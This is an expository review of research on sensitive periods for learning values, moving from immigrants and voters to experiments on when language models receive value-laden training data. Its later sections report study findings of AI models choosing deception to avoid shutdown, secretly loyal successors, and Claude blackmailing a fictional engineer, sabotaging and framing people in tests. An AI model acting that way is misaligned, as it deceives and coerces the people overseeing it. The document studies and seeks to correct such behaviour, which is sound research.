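Immigrants move from one set of norms to another at different ages. In *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) surveyed 232 people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver between the ages of 1 and 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. The participants rated how strongly they identified with Canadian and Chinese culture, using statements such as "I enjoy typical North American jokes and humor".

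Earlier studies had mostly questioned immigrants of about the same age, so those who had arrived youngest had also been in the country longest. Cheung and colleagues questioned people of a wider range of ages in Vancouver, so they could test whether each additional year in Canada had more effect on those who had arrived young. People who had arrived before about age 14.5 identified with Canada more strongly the longer they had lived there, but time in the country made no clear difference among later arrivals.

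The cut-off of 14.5 years is the age at arrival at which the benefit of each extra year was no longer distinguishable from zero in this sample. The statistical model assumed that this benefit declines in a straight line with age at arrival, so it could not have detected a sudden drop, such as a window closing. With more participants, the same gradual decline would have produced a later cut-off.

In a follow-up, Chudek, Cheung and Heine (2015) surveyed 569 immigrants to the United States online and found no similar sensitive period around age 14. People who had arrived younger, or had been there longer, again identified more with their new country. The first result may have been specific to Vancouver, where a large Chinese community lets adults live largely among other immigrants, while children have to go to school with Canadians. Cheung and colleagues also suggest that people who moved as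 children may have come from families with different incomes or reasons for leaving.

Neither age at arrival nor time in Canada predicted how strongly the Vancouver immigrants identified with Chinese culture. They apparently could acquire a new identity without losing the old one. This is a mixed result for correcting values, because a person could sincerely adopt a new norm and still keep the one it was meant to replace. The survey also asked about things like enjoying a country's jokes, and did not separately measure whether people shared its moral priorities.

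### Why age and generation are hard to separate

Studies of political attitudes have much larger samples, because pollsters have questioned people of all ages for decades. Many researchers have used these polls to test the impressionable years hypothesis, that people form their basic political outlook in late adolescence and early adulthood and change it little afterwards. One rival hypothesis is that people become steadily less open to change throughout life. Another is that they are open to change when young, resistant in middle age and more open again when old.

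All three are difficult to test with ordinary polls. If older voters are more conservative than younger ones, ageing may have made them so (an age effect), or they may have grown up in more conservative times (a cohort effect). Following them for ten years does not settle the matter, because any change could come from ageing or from events that affected everybody (a period effect). The three quantities are tied together:

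age = year of the survey − year of birth

Suppose support for a party rises by one point with every year of age, and nothing else matters. The poll results would be the same if support instead rose by one point each calendar year among people of every age, and was one point lower for each later year of birth. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by collecting more data of the same kind. Language researchers face the same problem.

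But the ambiguity applies only to straight-line trends. A bend that appears at the same birth year in one election after another is good evidence of a cohort effect. In *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021) found such bends among white Americans in the five presidential elections from 2000 to 2016. The curves had no common shape when they plotted the vote against age, but lined up when they plotted it against year of birth. Republican support peaked among people born around 1941 and 1968 and dipped among those born around 1952.

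### The impressionable years

To find out which years had left these marks, Ghitza and colleagues replaced the unexplained effect of birth year with the political events that each cohort had lived through. They measured events by the president's approval rating. A year's score was the rating minus 50, with the sign reversed for Democratic presidents, so a positive score meant a good year for Republicans. For someone born in 1959, the score was +21 at age one, under a popular Eisenhower, and −38 at age two, under an even more popular Kennedy. The model then added up these scores over a voter's life:

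generational effect = sum over all ages of (weight for that age × score in that year)

The researchers estimated the weights from 215,693 poll responses, accounting separately for age, election year, sex, race and region. They did not need to interview children. A 45-year-old questioned in 2012 had been 14 in 1981, when Reagan was popular, so the researchers could use the votes of many such people to estimate how much the events of that year still influenced their choices.

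Events in early childhood had almost no weight. The weights peaked between the ages of about 14 and 24, then fell to zero at around 60. An event at 18 counted nearly three times as much as one later in life, and by 40 a generation's preferred party was almost fixed. An ideal Bayesian learner in a stable world would give every year's evidence the same weight, so gradual accumulation of evidence does not by itself explain the peak.

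Later events could still outweigh early ones. White voters born in 1952 moved sharply towards the Democrats between the ages of about 9 and 14, under Kennedy and Johnson. According to the model, roughly 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events after 1968 then brought them back to near neutral. Losing the preference took them far longer than acquiring it, and they still voted more Democratic than people born in 1968.

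The model assumes that each event keeps its full weight for the rest of the voter's life, so it cannot test whether early impressions fade. It describes the average for each generation, not any one person's history, and it fits some groups much better than others. The generational effect was more than twice as large among non-Hispanic whites as among minorities. Ghitza and colleagues suggest this is because Black voters support the Democrats too consistently for generations to differ much, and because many immigrants spent their teenage years outside the United States.

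The peak could also arise because many people leave home, start work and vote for the first time between 14 and 24, and so may encounter more reasons to change their minds. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tested this possibility by comparing young and older adults who had the same exposure to Watergate, the scandal that forced Nixon to resign. The young adults still reacted more strongly. This suggests that they were more sensitive, at least to this event, but it does not show whether the cause was a more plastic brain or fewer settled opinions.

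Racial attitudes may settle a little earlier. Henry and Sears (2009) studied symbolic racism, which is prejudice expressed through political beliefs rather than claims of biological inferiority. Americans' answers were already largely consistent with one another by voting age. They became more consistent through adulthood and less so in old age, which fits the idea that people become more open to change again late in life. But consistency is only an indirect sign of resistance to change, since a person can hold consistent views and later abandon them all.

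### East Germany after reunification

East Germans lived under a communist regime from 1945 to 1990. Reunification then moved the whole population to the West's political and economic system within months. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, to study how far East Germans' preferences changed with the system. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said whether the state or private organisations should provide financial security for the old, the sick, the unemployed, families and people who need care.

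Comparing East Germans with West Germans of the same age removes any effect of age or period that both groups share. East Germans were more likely to want the state to take responsibility, even after the researchers allowed for income, education, work and family circumstances. They were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how well a person does in life.

The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Someone born in 1930 was already 15 when the regime's influence began, whereas someone born in 1970 spent all of childhood under it. If early childhood were decisive, the younger person should have been affected more. But the finding does not show that length of exposure was the cause, because the younger person had also spent part of early adulthood in the new system by 1997 and may have adapted faster.

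East Germans' preferences were moving towards those of West Germans. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate. About a third of the convergence came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest came from individuals changing their minds. This is strong evidence that adults can revise a political value they have held for decades.

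The comparison is not a randomised experiment, because people could choose to leave the East. About 3 million did so before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million, and those who disliked state control may have been especially likely to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if migration alone had caused the gap, the same people's views should not have converged after 1990. They also report that average incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war. Their reply rules out migration as the whole explanation, but migration could still explain part of the gap. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) recommend more caution about all research on communism's lasting effects.

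Convergence later slowed. *East and West Germans show preference for different government systems* (2023) reports that a follow-up by Mariia Bondar, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues still found a difference 27 years after reunification. The difference also appeared among people born after 1990, and Fuchs-Schündeln concludes that parents pass these preferences on. A sensitive period cannot explain why people who never lived under communism have the preferences it encouraged. Something must still be reproducing them, such as family conversation, local institutions or continuing economic differences.

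### Settled views and settled lives

Panel studies have found that people's basic party loyalties often change little over several decades. The end of a sensitive period would produce this stability, but so would stable surroundings. By middle age, many people have chosen a partner, friends, an occupation and a source of news, all of which may keep reinforcing their existing views. Researchers can separate the two explanations only when people's surroundings change after the supposed sensitive period has ended, as happened to most East Germans.

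Researchers also have to separate real change from noise. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 3 out of 7 in one interview and 5 in the next. If her disposition is settled and she just answered differently that day, her third answer should tend to return towards 3. If she has changed her mind, it should stay near 5. Two interviews with one person are not enough to tell which happened. In the German survey, however, random fluctuation would have moved answers in both directions, so it would not have brought the average East German steadily closer to the average West German.

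Adults can also change their political views without moving to a new system. *The Political Impact of Economic Change* (Bartels and Cramer, 2018) studied Americans from the high-school class of 1965, whose political views diverged in adulthood, with upwardly mobile people moving away from the rest. Bartels and Cramer link much of this divergence to the high inflation and unemployment of 1973 to 1982, when the group was roughly 26 to 35. Most of those years fall after the age at which Ghitza and colleagues found events had the most influence, but well before the age at which events stopped having an effect. The study cannot show that economic success caused the change in views, since upwardly mobile people may have differed from the others beforehand.

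### A later and more gradual period

On this evidence, many social and political values are probably easiest to influence well after infancy, from middle childhood for norms about sharing to the late teens for party preference. They probably then keep changing for decades, but more slowly. A bad political influence at 16 would do more lasting harm than the same influence at three, and a correction at 35 could work but would take longer than one at 18.

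Vision and attachment develop much earlier than values. Kittens' sight is most vulnerable in the first months of life, and the debate over attachment concerns roughly the first two years. Knudsen's account would predict the later timing for values. It also makes practical sense, because children can seek comfort long before they can follow an argument about public policy.

The kind of experience differs as well. The kittens lacked normal input to one eye, whereas an East German teenager had plenty of social experience and learned a specific view from it. Later learning had to compete with that view, but the teenager could still understand the alternative. This may be why there is no good evidence of a critical period for political values, though there does seem to be a sensitive one.

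This timetable may not apply to every value. Preferences about the welfare state depend partly on beliefs about how the economy works, and new facts can change those beliefs. Concern for other people's suffering may start to form much earlier, and the reduction in callous-unemotional traits among fostered boys suggests that it depends on how caregivers respond to a small child's distress. A person could reach adolescence still open-minded about politics but already inclined to ignore other people's pain.

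Where later change is possible, it may depend as much on company as on age. Whether the isolated mice recovered depended on their company. East Germans entered a new economic system in 1990, but most still had the same parents, neighbours and colleagues, who had also learned the old norms. An adult who moved alone to western Germany would have had more contact with the new norms. Comparing these movers with people of the same age who stayed would help show how much of the slow convergence came from age and how much from the people around them, if researchers had measured both groups' views before the move.

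## Language models given value-laden data early or late in pretraining

Developers can choose when a language model first trains on a given kind of text, whereas experimenters can't choose when a child first meets a bad influence. Most developers don't deliberately teach values until post-training. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that this is too late. They think post-training adds values only superficially to skills and habits the model already has, which would explain why a cunning prompt can so often get round those values. They expect values and knowledge to be much harder to separate if a model learns them together.

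Aydin and colleagues would do this by rewriting the training text. Pretraining text comes from a huge number of authors, and a model learns to imitate all of them without settling on one point of view. The rewritten text would present the experience of a single narrator, an "I" who reads *Moby Dick*, learns about forestry from a kind grandfather and takes part in conversations instead of overhearing them. The material would get harder during training, moving from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. All of it would reflect a chosen set of values, from the first token. An existing language model would do the rewriting, because there is too much text to rewrite by hand.

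The proposal contains no experiments. Aydin and colleagues compare it to raising a child, but admit that such analogies can mislead and that early values may be only one layer of protection. They also suggest that the "window for deep, robust alignment" may have closed by the time post-training starts. Alignment here means agreement between a model's behaviour and human values, so they are suggesting that values may have a critical period. The comparison with children does little to support this, because people seem to form many of their values from middle childhood onwards, after learning a great deal about the world. Experiments on models are better evidence, and three research teams have since published relevant ones.

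### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or fight being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether such text affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. For some models they added documents written by other language models, such as mock news articles, research papers and film plots, each describing an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and took a misaligned action in the other, meaning one against the wishes of the people it worked for, such as deceiving them to avoid being shut down.

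The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers asked every question in eight versions, with different wordings and both orders of the options. They based the documents on the scenarios in 2,671 questions and held back the other 1,503 to check that a model had not simply learned the answers.

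Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training, as about 1 percent of the text, cut this to 9 percent. On held-out questions, the share fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing most of the text about AI was less effective, reducing the share on the first set of questions from 45 to 31 percent.

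To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained more models that saw the documents only late. For some, they spread half a billion tokens of documents through midtraining. For others, they added a final stage of a billion tokens, half of it documents and half repeated midtraining text. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that the documents covered.

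| When the researchers added the documents | Well-behaved AI, before → after post-training | Misbehaving AI, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 → 34.9 | 44.7 → 34.9 |
| Throughout | 9.2 → 13.2 | 50.8 → 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 → 24.2 | 67.2 → 44.6 |
| End only | 0.9 → 15.2 | 73.5 → 45.7 |

Before post-training, later documents had the larger effect, whether they were good or bad. Post-training then removed much of the difference. A model given good documents only at the end did almost as well as one given them throughout, even though it had seen one eleventh as much of this text. The remaining gap of two percentage points is barely larger than the uncertainty from the wording of the questions. When the researchers told both models to act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the rates were 9.4 and 9.3 percent.

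Adding good documents only in midtraining worked less well than adding them earlier or later, which doesn't fit a simple rule that earlier is better or that later is better. These documents made up only 1 percent of the midtraining text but half of the text in the final stage, so concentration may matter as well as timing. The result could also be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

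The learning rate had fallen to 4 percent of its peak by the end of ordinary pretraining, but Tice and colleagues raised it to three quarters of the peak for midtraining and again for the final stage. This gave the late documents an advantage that the late sharp images in the blur experiments lacked. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn values late when the learning rate is high, but it does not show whether the same documents would have worked at the low rate that pretraining ended with.

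Most surprisingly, a model that saw documents about misbehaving AI throughout training was less misaligned after post-training (26.9 percent) than one that never saw them (34.9 percent). The two models that saw them only late in training ended up worse than the baseline. A critical period for bad values would have produced the opposite pattern. Tice and colleagues suggest, following *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), that seeing many early examples of bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to isolate and suppress that behaviour. If so, the bad text acted like the shuffled labels in the image experiments, which left the useful features intact.

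That explanation may be incomplete. In the model with bad documents throughout, misaligned choices fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training and while the share of bad documents stayed the same. The researchers have no explanation for this. Their post-training was also not a strong test of late correction, because its safety examples mostly dealt with users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, and none dealt with AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

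### Safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared different times for introducing safety material to models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The models began with text free of harmful content, and the researchers started mixing in safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. This material included harmful web text rewritten to explain why the behaviour it described was dangerous, and harmful requests followed by refusals. Another model trained only on the safe text.

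For one set of models, harmful passages in the training data also had a special marker scattered through them, so the models learned to predict the marker when a text was turning harmful. A search method called SafeBeam develops ten possible continuations of a reply at once and uses these predictions to drop the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The main score was how often a model went along with a harmful request. The safest starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its replies:

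| Test | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After post-training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20 percent | 0 percent |
| Against attack phrases optimised for each model | No clear difference | 20 or 60 percent |

Models that started earlier also trained on more safety material in total. Later starts often did better under ordinary generation despite training on less of it, but the extra material could explain why the earliest start usually did best with SafeBeam, because that model had the most training in predicting the marker.

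Sam and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a model needs some general knowledge before safety training, and that very early safety training teaches it only shallow rules. They found that when safety training started earlier, a simple classifier could better separate safe from harmful text using the activity in the network's last layer. But the model with the clearest separation was often not the safest under ordinary generation, so a model may distinguish harmful text well and still produce it.

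The model that never received any safety material was the least safe before post-training. Tice and colleagues had also found that removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. In both cases, removing bad text may not have taught the model a better response to a bad situation.

The experiment provides less evidence about correcting bad values than its design might suggest. The text that came before the safety material was harmless, so models that started on the safety material late had missed some of that training but had not learned bad values. Refusing harmful requests is also only a small part of having good values. The error bands in the main safety results come from sampling each model's answers five times, and the researchers apparently trained only one model for each starting point and type of material.

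### Reflections from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the model-raising proposal. The team, which included Aydin and two other proponents of model raising, kept the proposal's first-person voice and early start but did not change the order of the training text.

The researchers began with a constitution of 35 principles on matters such as honesty, harm and the use of power. They then had another language model read part of each of about a tenth of the training documents and write a short first-person comment assessing that part against the principles. They inserted each comment, or reflection, at a random point in its document. Half of the annotated text came from documents that an automatic classifier had rated harmful, and half from harmless ones. Every reflection began with a special marker, which was also used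 to begin the assistant's replies in post-training. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the text.

One model trained on the reflections from the first token, a second only in midtraining (here, the final stage of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero), a third in both periods, and a fourth not at all. For the midtraining-only model, the annotated documents were repeated in midtraining, and the model trained only on the reflections in them. The early and late models therefore learned from exactly the same reflections, so this experiment avoids the difference in quantity that complicates the other two.

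The models below have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about the constitution, the early model chose the right action 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for the model without reflections. Adding the reflections only in midtraining had very little effect.

The early model also chose risky actions, such as deception, less often in moral dilemmas that its training had never targeted. Its rate was about 18 percentage points lower than that of the model without reflections and 19 points lower than that of the midtraining-only model. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report it or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. Across all the dilemmas, truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the early model's choices, while learning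 and creativity ranked highest in those of the other two models.

On harmful requests, the midtraining-only model did at least as well as the model given the data early. Minder and colleagues conclude that midtraining is enough to teach a model to resist attempts to make it misbehave, but that training its deeper priorities has to start earlier.

### How strong the early advantage is

The early model's advantage on the dilemmas grew with scale. It was about 4 points over the midtraining-only model when the models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger models. On the hardest constitution questions, the advantage rose from about 7 to 14 points. However, the researchers compared only two scales, and increased the number of parameters and the amount of text together. They also report only one training run of each version, so the apparent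 growth rests on a single comparison at each scale, and their confidence intervals do not include the variation between runs.

The advantage was large in dilemmas about deception and power-seeking, but in dilemmas about whether an AI should resist being changed by humans, the model without reflections made the fewest bad choices. The model trained early on good values was therefore no more willing to accept correction, which would matter a great deal if some of those values turned out to be wrong.

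Most of the advantage also appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the early model scored 52.1 percent on the constitution questions and the model without reflections scored 49.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap on the dilemmas was 2.8 points. Minder and colleagues then post-trained every model on the same examples of an assistant replying in the voice of the reflections. They call this step persona binding, because it attaches the assistant to a character that the model learned in pretraining. When they used ordinary replies to the same prompts instead, the early model lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas.

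The content of pretraining still mattered. One experiment removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model given reflections early in pretraining still cited those articles at about a fifth of the usual rate, while the model without reflections never cited them. Increasing the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60 percent made all the models better at refusing harmful requests. It hardly changed their scores on the constitution or the dilemmas, so it did not make up for a lack of early reflections.

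A different kind of late training might have done so, because the midtraining-only model was also at a disadvantage in its learning rate. The rate stayed at its peak for most of pretraining and then fell steadily to zero. The early model learned from most of its reflections at the peak rate, whereas the midtraining-only model learned from all of them while the rate was falling, at half the peak on average. That stage took nearly three times as many steps as an ordinary final stage, which may have made up for some of this.

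The late model also never learned a document and the reflection on it at the same time. That may matter, because early reflections improved the smaller models' results on the constitution questions by almost nothing when the researchers switched off learning from the harmful documents around them. This supports the idea that a model should learn facts and values together, but it does not show that the model has to do so early. To test this, the researchers would have to hold back the annotated documents until midtraining and then train on each whole document at the full learning rate.

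### Why the results differ

The three experiments kept different things equal:

| | Tice and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 and 3 billion |
| Text before a late start | Ordinary web text | Safe text only | Ordinary web text |
| Amount of value-laden text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, 0.5 billion late | More with an earlier start | Same reflections early or late |
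| Repetition | Documents about once | Not matched | Reflections once, but documents twice in the late version |
| Post-training | Same for all, on other safety topics | Same for all, with refusals | Same for all, in the voice of the reflections |
| Training runs per version | One | Apparently one | One |
| Measures | Choices in scenarios about AI | Compliance with harmful requests | Constitution questions, moral dilemmas, harmful requests |
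| Best timing after post-training | Throughout, with end-only close behind | Depends on the test | From the start for values, midtraining for refusals |

The two experiments conflict little on harmful requests. Minder and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues as showing that earlier safety training makes models more robust, but under ordinary generation, starting somewhat later was usually safest. In both experiments, models learned to refuse even when safety training began after the start of pretraining.

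The real disagreement is about choices between competing priorities. Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked well, while Minder and colleagues found that late reflections had no effect. Scale cannot explain the difference, because if the advantage of early data grew with model size and training text, it should have been largest in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, where it was small.

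The content of the material may explain part of the difference. The documents described an AI in the situation that the test later asked about and stated the right choice, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to infer what they implied for a new dilemma. A model may be able to learn explicit descriptions of good conduct late but need much more varied experience to form a general priority. Documents shown only at the end worked nearly as well on the questions that Tice and colleagues held back, which weakens this explanation a little. But those questions still came from writing about AI safety, so they were closer to the documents than the drug-trial dilemma was to the reflections.

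Learning rates and post-training may explain the rest. Training on the late documents began after the researchers had raised the learning rate, while training on the late reflections took place as the rate was falling. The post-training that followed the documents also covered different topics, and Minder and colleagues found that an early advantage can stay hidden unless post-training reveals it. Better matched post-training might therefore have favoured the model trained on the documents throughout.

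None of the three experiments isolates early exposure, because the "early" models went on receiving the value-laden text until the end of pretraining. They compare long exposure with exposure that starts late, much as late-rescue experiments do with kittens. A sliding-window experiment would be more informative. One copy of a model would get the documents only in the first tenth of training and another only in the last tenth, at the same learning rate, and both would then go through the same post-training.

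### Bad text first and better text later

Bad text followed by good text is the order most relevant to correction. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tested it in a tiny, four-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use. In one version, the share of misaligned data fell from 80 to 5 percent during pretraining, and in another it rose from 5 to 80 percent. Two more versions kept the share at 5 or 80 percent throughout. The researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds, so chance is less likely to explain the results than in the larger experiments.

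At the end of pretraining, the network trained on bad data early behaved better than the one trained on it late. Fine-tuning reversed the order. The early network ended up about as misaligned as the one trained on 80 percent bad data throughout, although it had seen much less bad data, while the late network behaved about as well as the one trained on only 5 percent throughout. This is the pattern a critical period would produce. A developer who tested the networks only before fine-tuning would have chosen the one that ended up more misaligned.

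This result also contradicts the finding that early documents about misbehaving AI did no lasting harm, but the conditions were very different. Those documents made up 1 percent of the text, not 80 percent, and continued to the end of pretraining. The tiny network also went through its data many times, since its saved copies were 40 epochs apart. Repeated training on a narrow early set did lasting damage in image classifiers and robots too, whereas a large language model sees most of its text only a few times. The result is a reason to test the same order in a large model, but a poor basis for predicting the outcome.

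### Adding values to a finished model

Developers who already have a trained model cannot change the data it saw early in pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, more compassionate towards animals. They chose this value partly because ordinary training does little to address it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, that associated concern for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

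On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, graded by another model, the first copy scored 76.8 percent and the second 40.4 percent. Although the documents never mentioned compassion for people, training on them produced more of it than training on similar documents about urban density. However, the first copy had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format of the data may not be the main reason for its higher score. Its advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not vary when the model learned the values, but they suggest that values may last better if a model learns them before post-training, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment, than if they are added to a finished assistant.

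The content of late training examples seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and did not give in. The average rate of bad behaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

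In another set of examples, a user faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI itself was under no temptation. Three million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to about 1 percent, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of reasoned examples that closely resembled the test. Most of the benefit depended on the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

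Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about those principles, together with stories about admirable AI characters. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that also looks at teaching models the rationale behind desired behaviour.

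All this training came after pretraining, so its results are evidence against a strict critical period, at least for the conduct these tests measure. They do not show that late teaching is as good as early teaching, because Anthropic did not train a comparison model on the same material from the start. The advantage of reasons over examples alone fits the account of crowding out, in which a model can get familiar cases right without replacing the old rule. An explanation that applies to many situations makes that harder.

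Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in Claude's earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tasks in which the model acts on its own using software. They suggest that in such a task, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining text. In a related test of sabotage, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so post-training had evidently tied some of the good behaviour to the name "Claude".

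## How well early-learned behaviour survives later training in language models

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, so values a model learns early may not last without special protection, even if the later data has nothing to do with values. The test closest to human development uses languages, because researchers can teach a model two languages in either order.

### One language after another

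Adults who emigrate usually keep their first language but struggle to master a new one, whereas young children learn the new one easily and can lose the old one completely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, each with fewer than 140 million parameters, on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish. They trained some models on both languages from the start, and others on six passes through one language followed by six through the other.

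The models differed from people in both respects. Models that started English late ended up at least as good at it as models that learned both languages together. After switching to English, they rapidly forgot almost all of their first language. Going through the training data for each language 48 times instead of six did not prevent a large loss, but continued exposure to the first language did.

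To imitate the human pattern, the researchers had to reduce the models' plasticity artificially. When a model switched languages, they added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the first language:

loss = loss on new language + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value at the end of training on the first language, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, as in the experiments on blurred images. The penalty works like the brakes on plasticity in the brain. With a large λ, the models kept their first language but learned hardly any of the second. With a small λ, they learned the second and lost the first. With intermediate values, they partly kept the first language and learned the second much less well, and extra training did not overcome this limit.

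These results refute the claim that any successful learner must develop a critical period for language. They are only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, since brains and language models differ in many ways. The models also began the second language with a new optimiser, the part of the training program that sets the size of each update, so small updates late in training probably did not limit how well they learned it.

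A network can retain a trace of a language it has forgotten. The speech recognisers relearned their first language faster than networks that had never been trained on it. Plantinga and colleagues found that these recognisers also needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than ones that had started with a different, related language. This advantage was almost as large as the first, so the benefit came mostly from early training on that particular language and not from early practice in general. More early exposure did not always strengthen the trace, which in three of four language pairs peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then declined slightly.

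One result from Constantinescu and colleagues suggests something similar, although they did not measure relearning speed. After training switched to a second language, scores in the first language fell less on tests that allowed some retraining in it than on a grammar test that allowed none.

### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to displace. They claim that an aligned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned again, which they call elasticity.

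The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text into a smaller file.

Ji and colleagues then treat a model trained on several datasets as a program that compresses all of them together. Its predictions blend the datasets in proportion to their sizes:

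blended probability = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Suppose n₁ is the amount of pretraining text, n₂ the much smaller amount of alignment data, and n₃ a still smaller dataset that somebody adds later. As n₃ grows, the model fits both of the others less well. Under some assumptions about how the text is distributed, Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

loss of fit to alignment data ≈ (n₁ / n₂) × loss of fit to pretraining data

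If a model is trained on a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment data, later training worsens its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. The two datasets are like a stiff spring joined to a weak one, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further.

This proof describes a model that learns from all its data at once, so it can explain why a larger dataset would dominate but not why an earlier one would. It also leaves out forgetting. Constantinescu and colleagues gave their models equal amounts of two languages. A blend weighted by size would have preserved both, but the models kept only the later one.

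Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned a model in three stages, saved a copy after each, and collected every copy's answers to new questions. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as resistance to alignment. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss could also have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

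In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in larger models, and in versions of one model that had trained on more text.

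This fits elasticity, but there are other explanations. The versions pretrained on more text had also trained for longer, which can make a model more fragile in general. The second dataset taught the opposite of the first, so the models may have learned a new behaviour instead of returning to an old one. A more convincing test would be to train two copies of a pretrained model towards opposite behaviours, then train both on neutral text. If elasticity is real, both should move back towards the original model's behaviour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their account over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

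### The same data, moved earlier

Pretraining normally comes first and uses far more text than later training, so its influence could come from its order or its amount of data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, partly separated the two by keeping the amount of target data fixed. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Every model saw each music text once, but the researchers varied how many of these texts they mixed into pretraining and how many they saved for post-training.

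Moving music texts from post-training to pretraining made the models worse at predicting music texts immediately after post-training. After further training on chemistry, however, these models predicted music texts better than those trained on more of them in post-training, so earlier exposure made the learning last longer. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the texts between the two stages.

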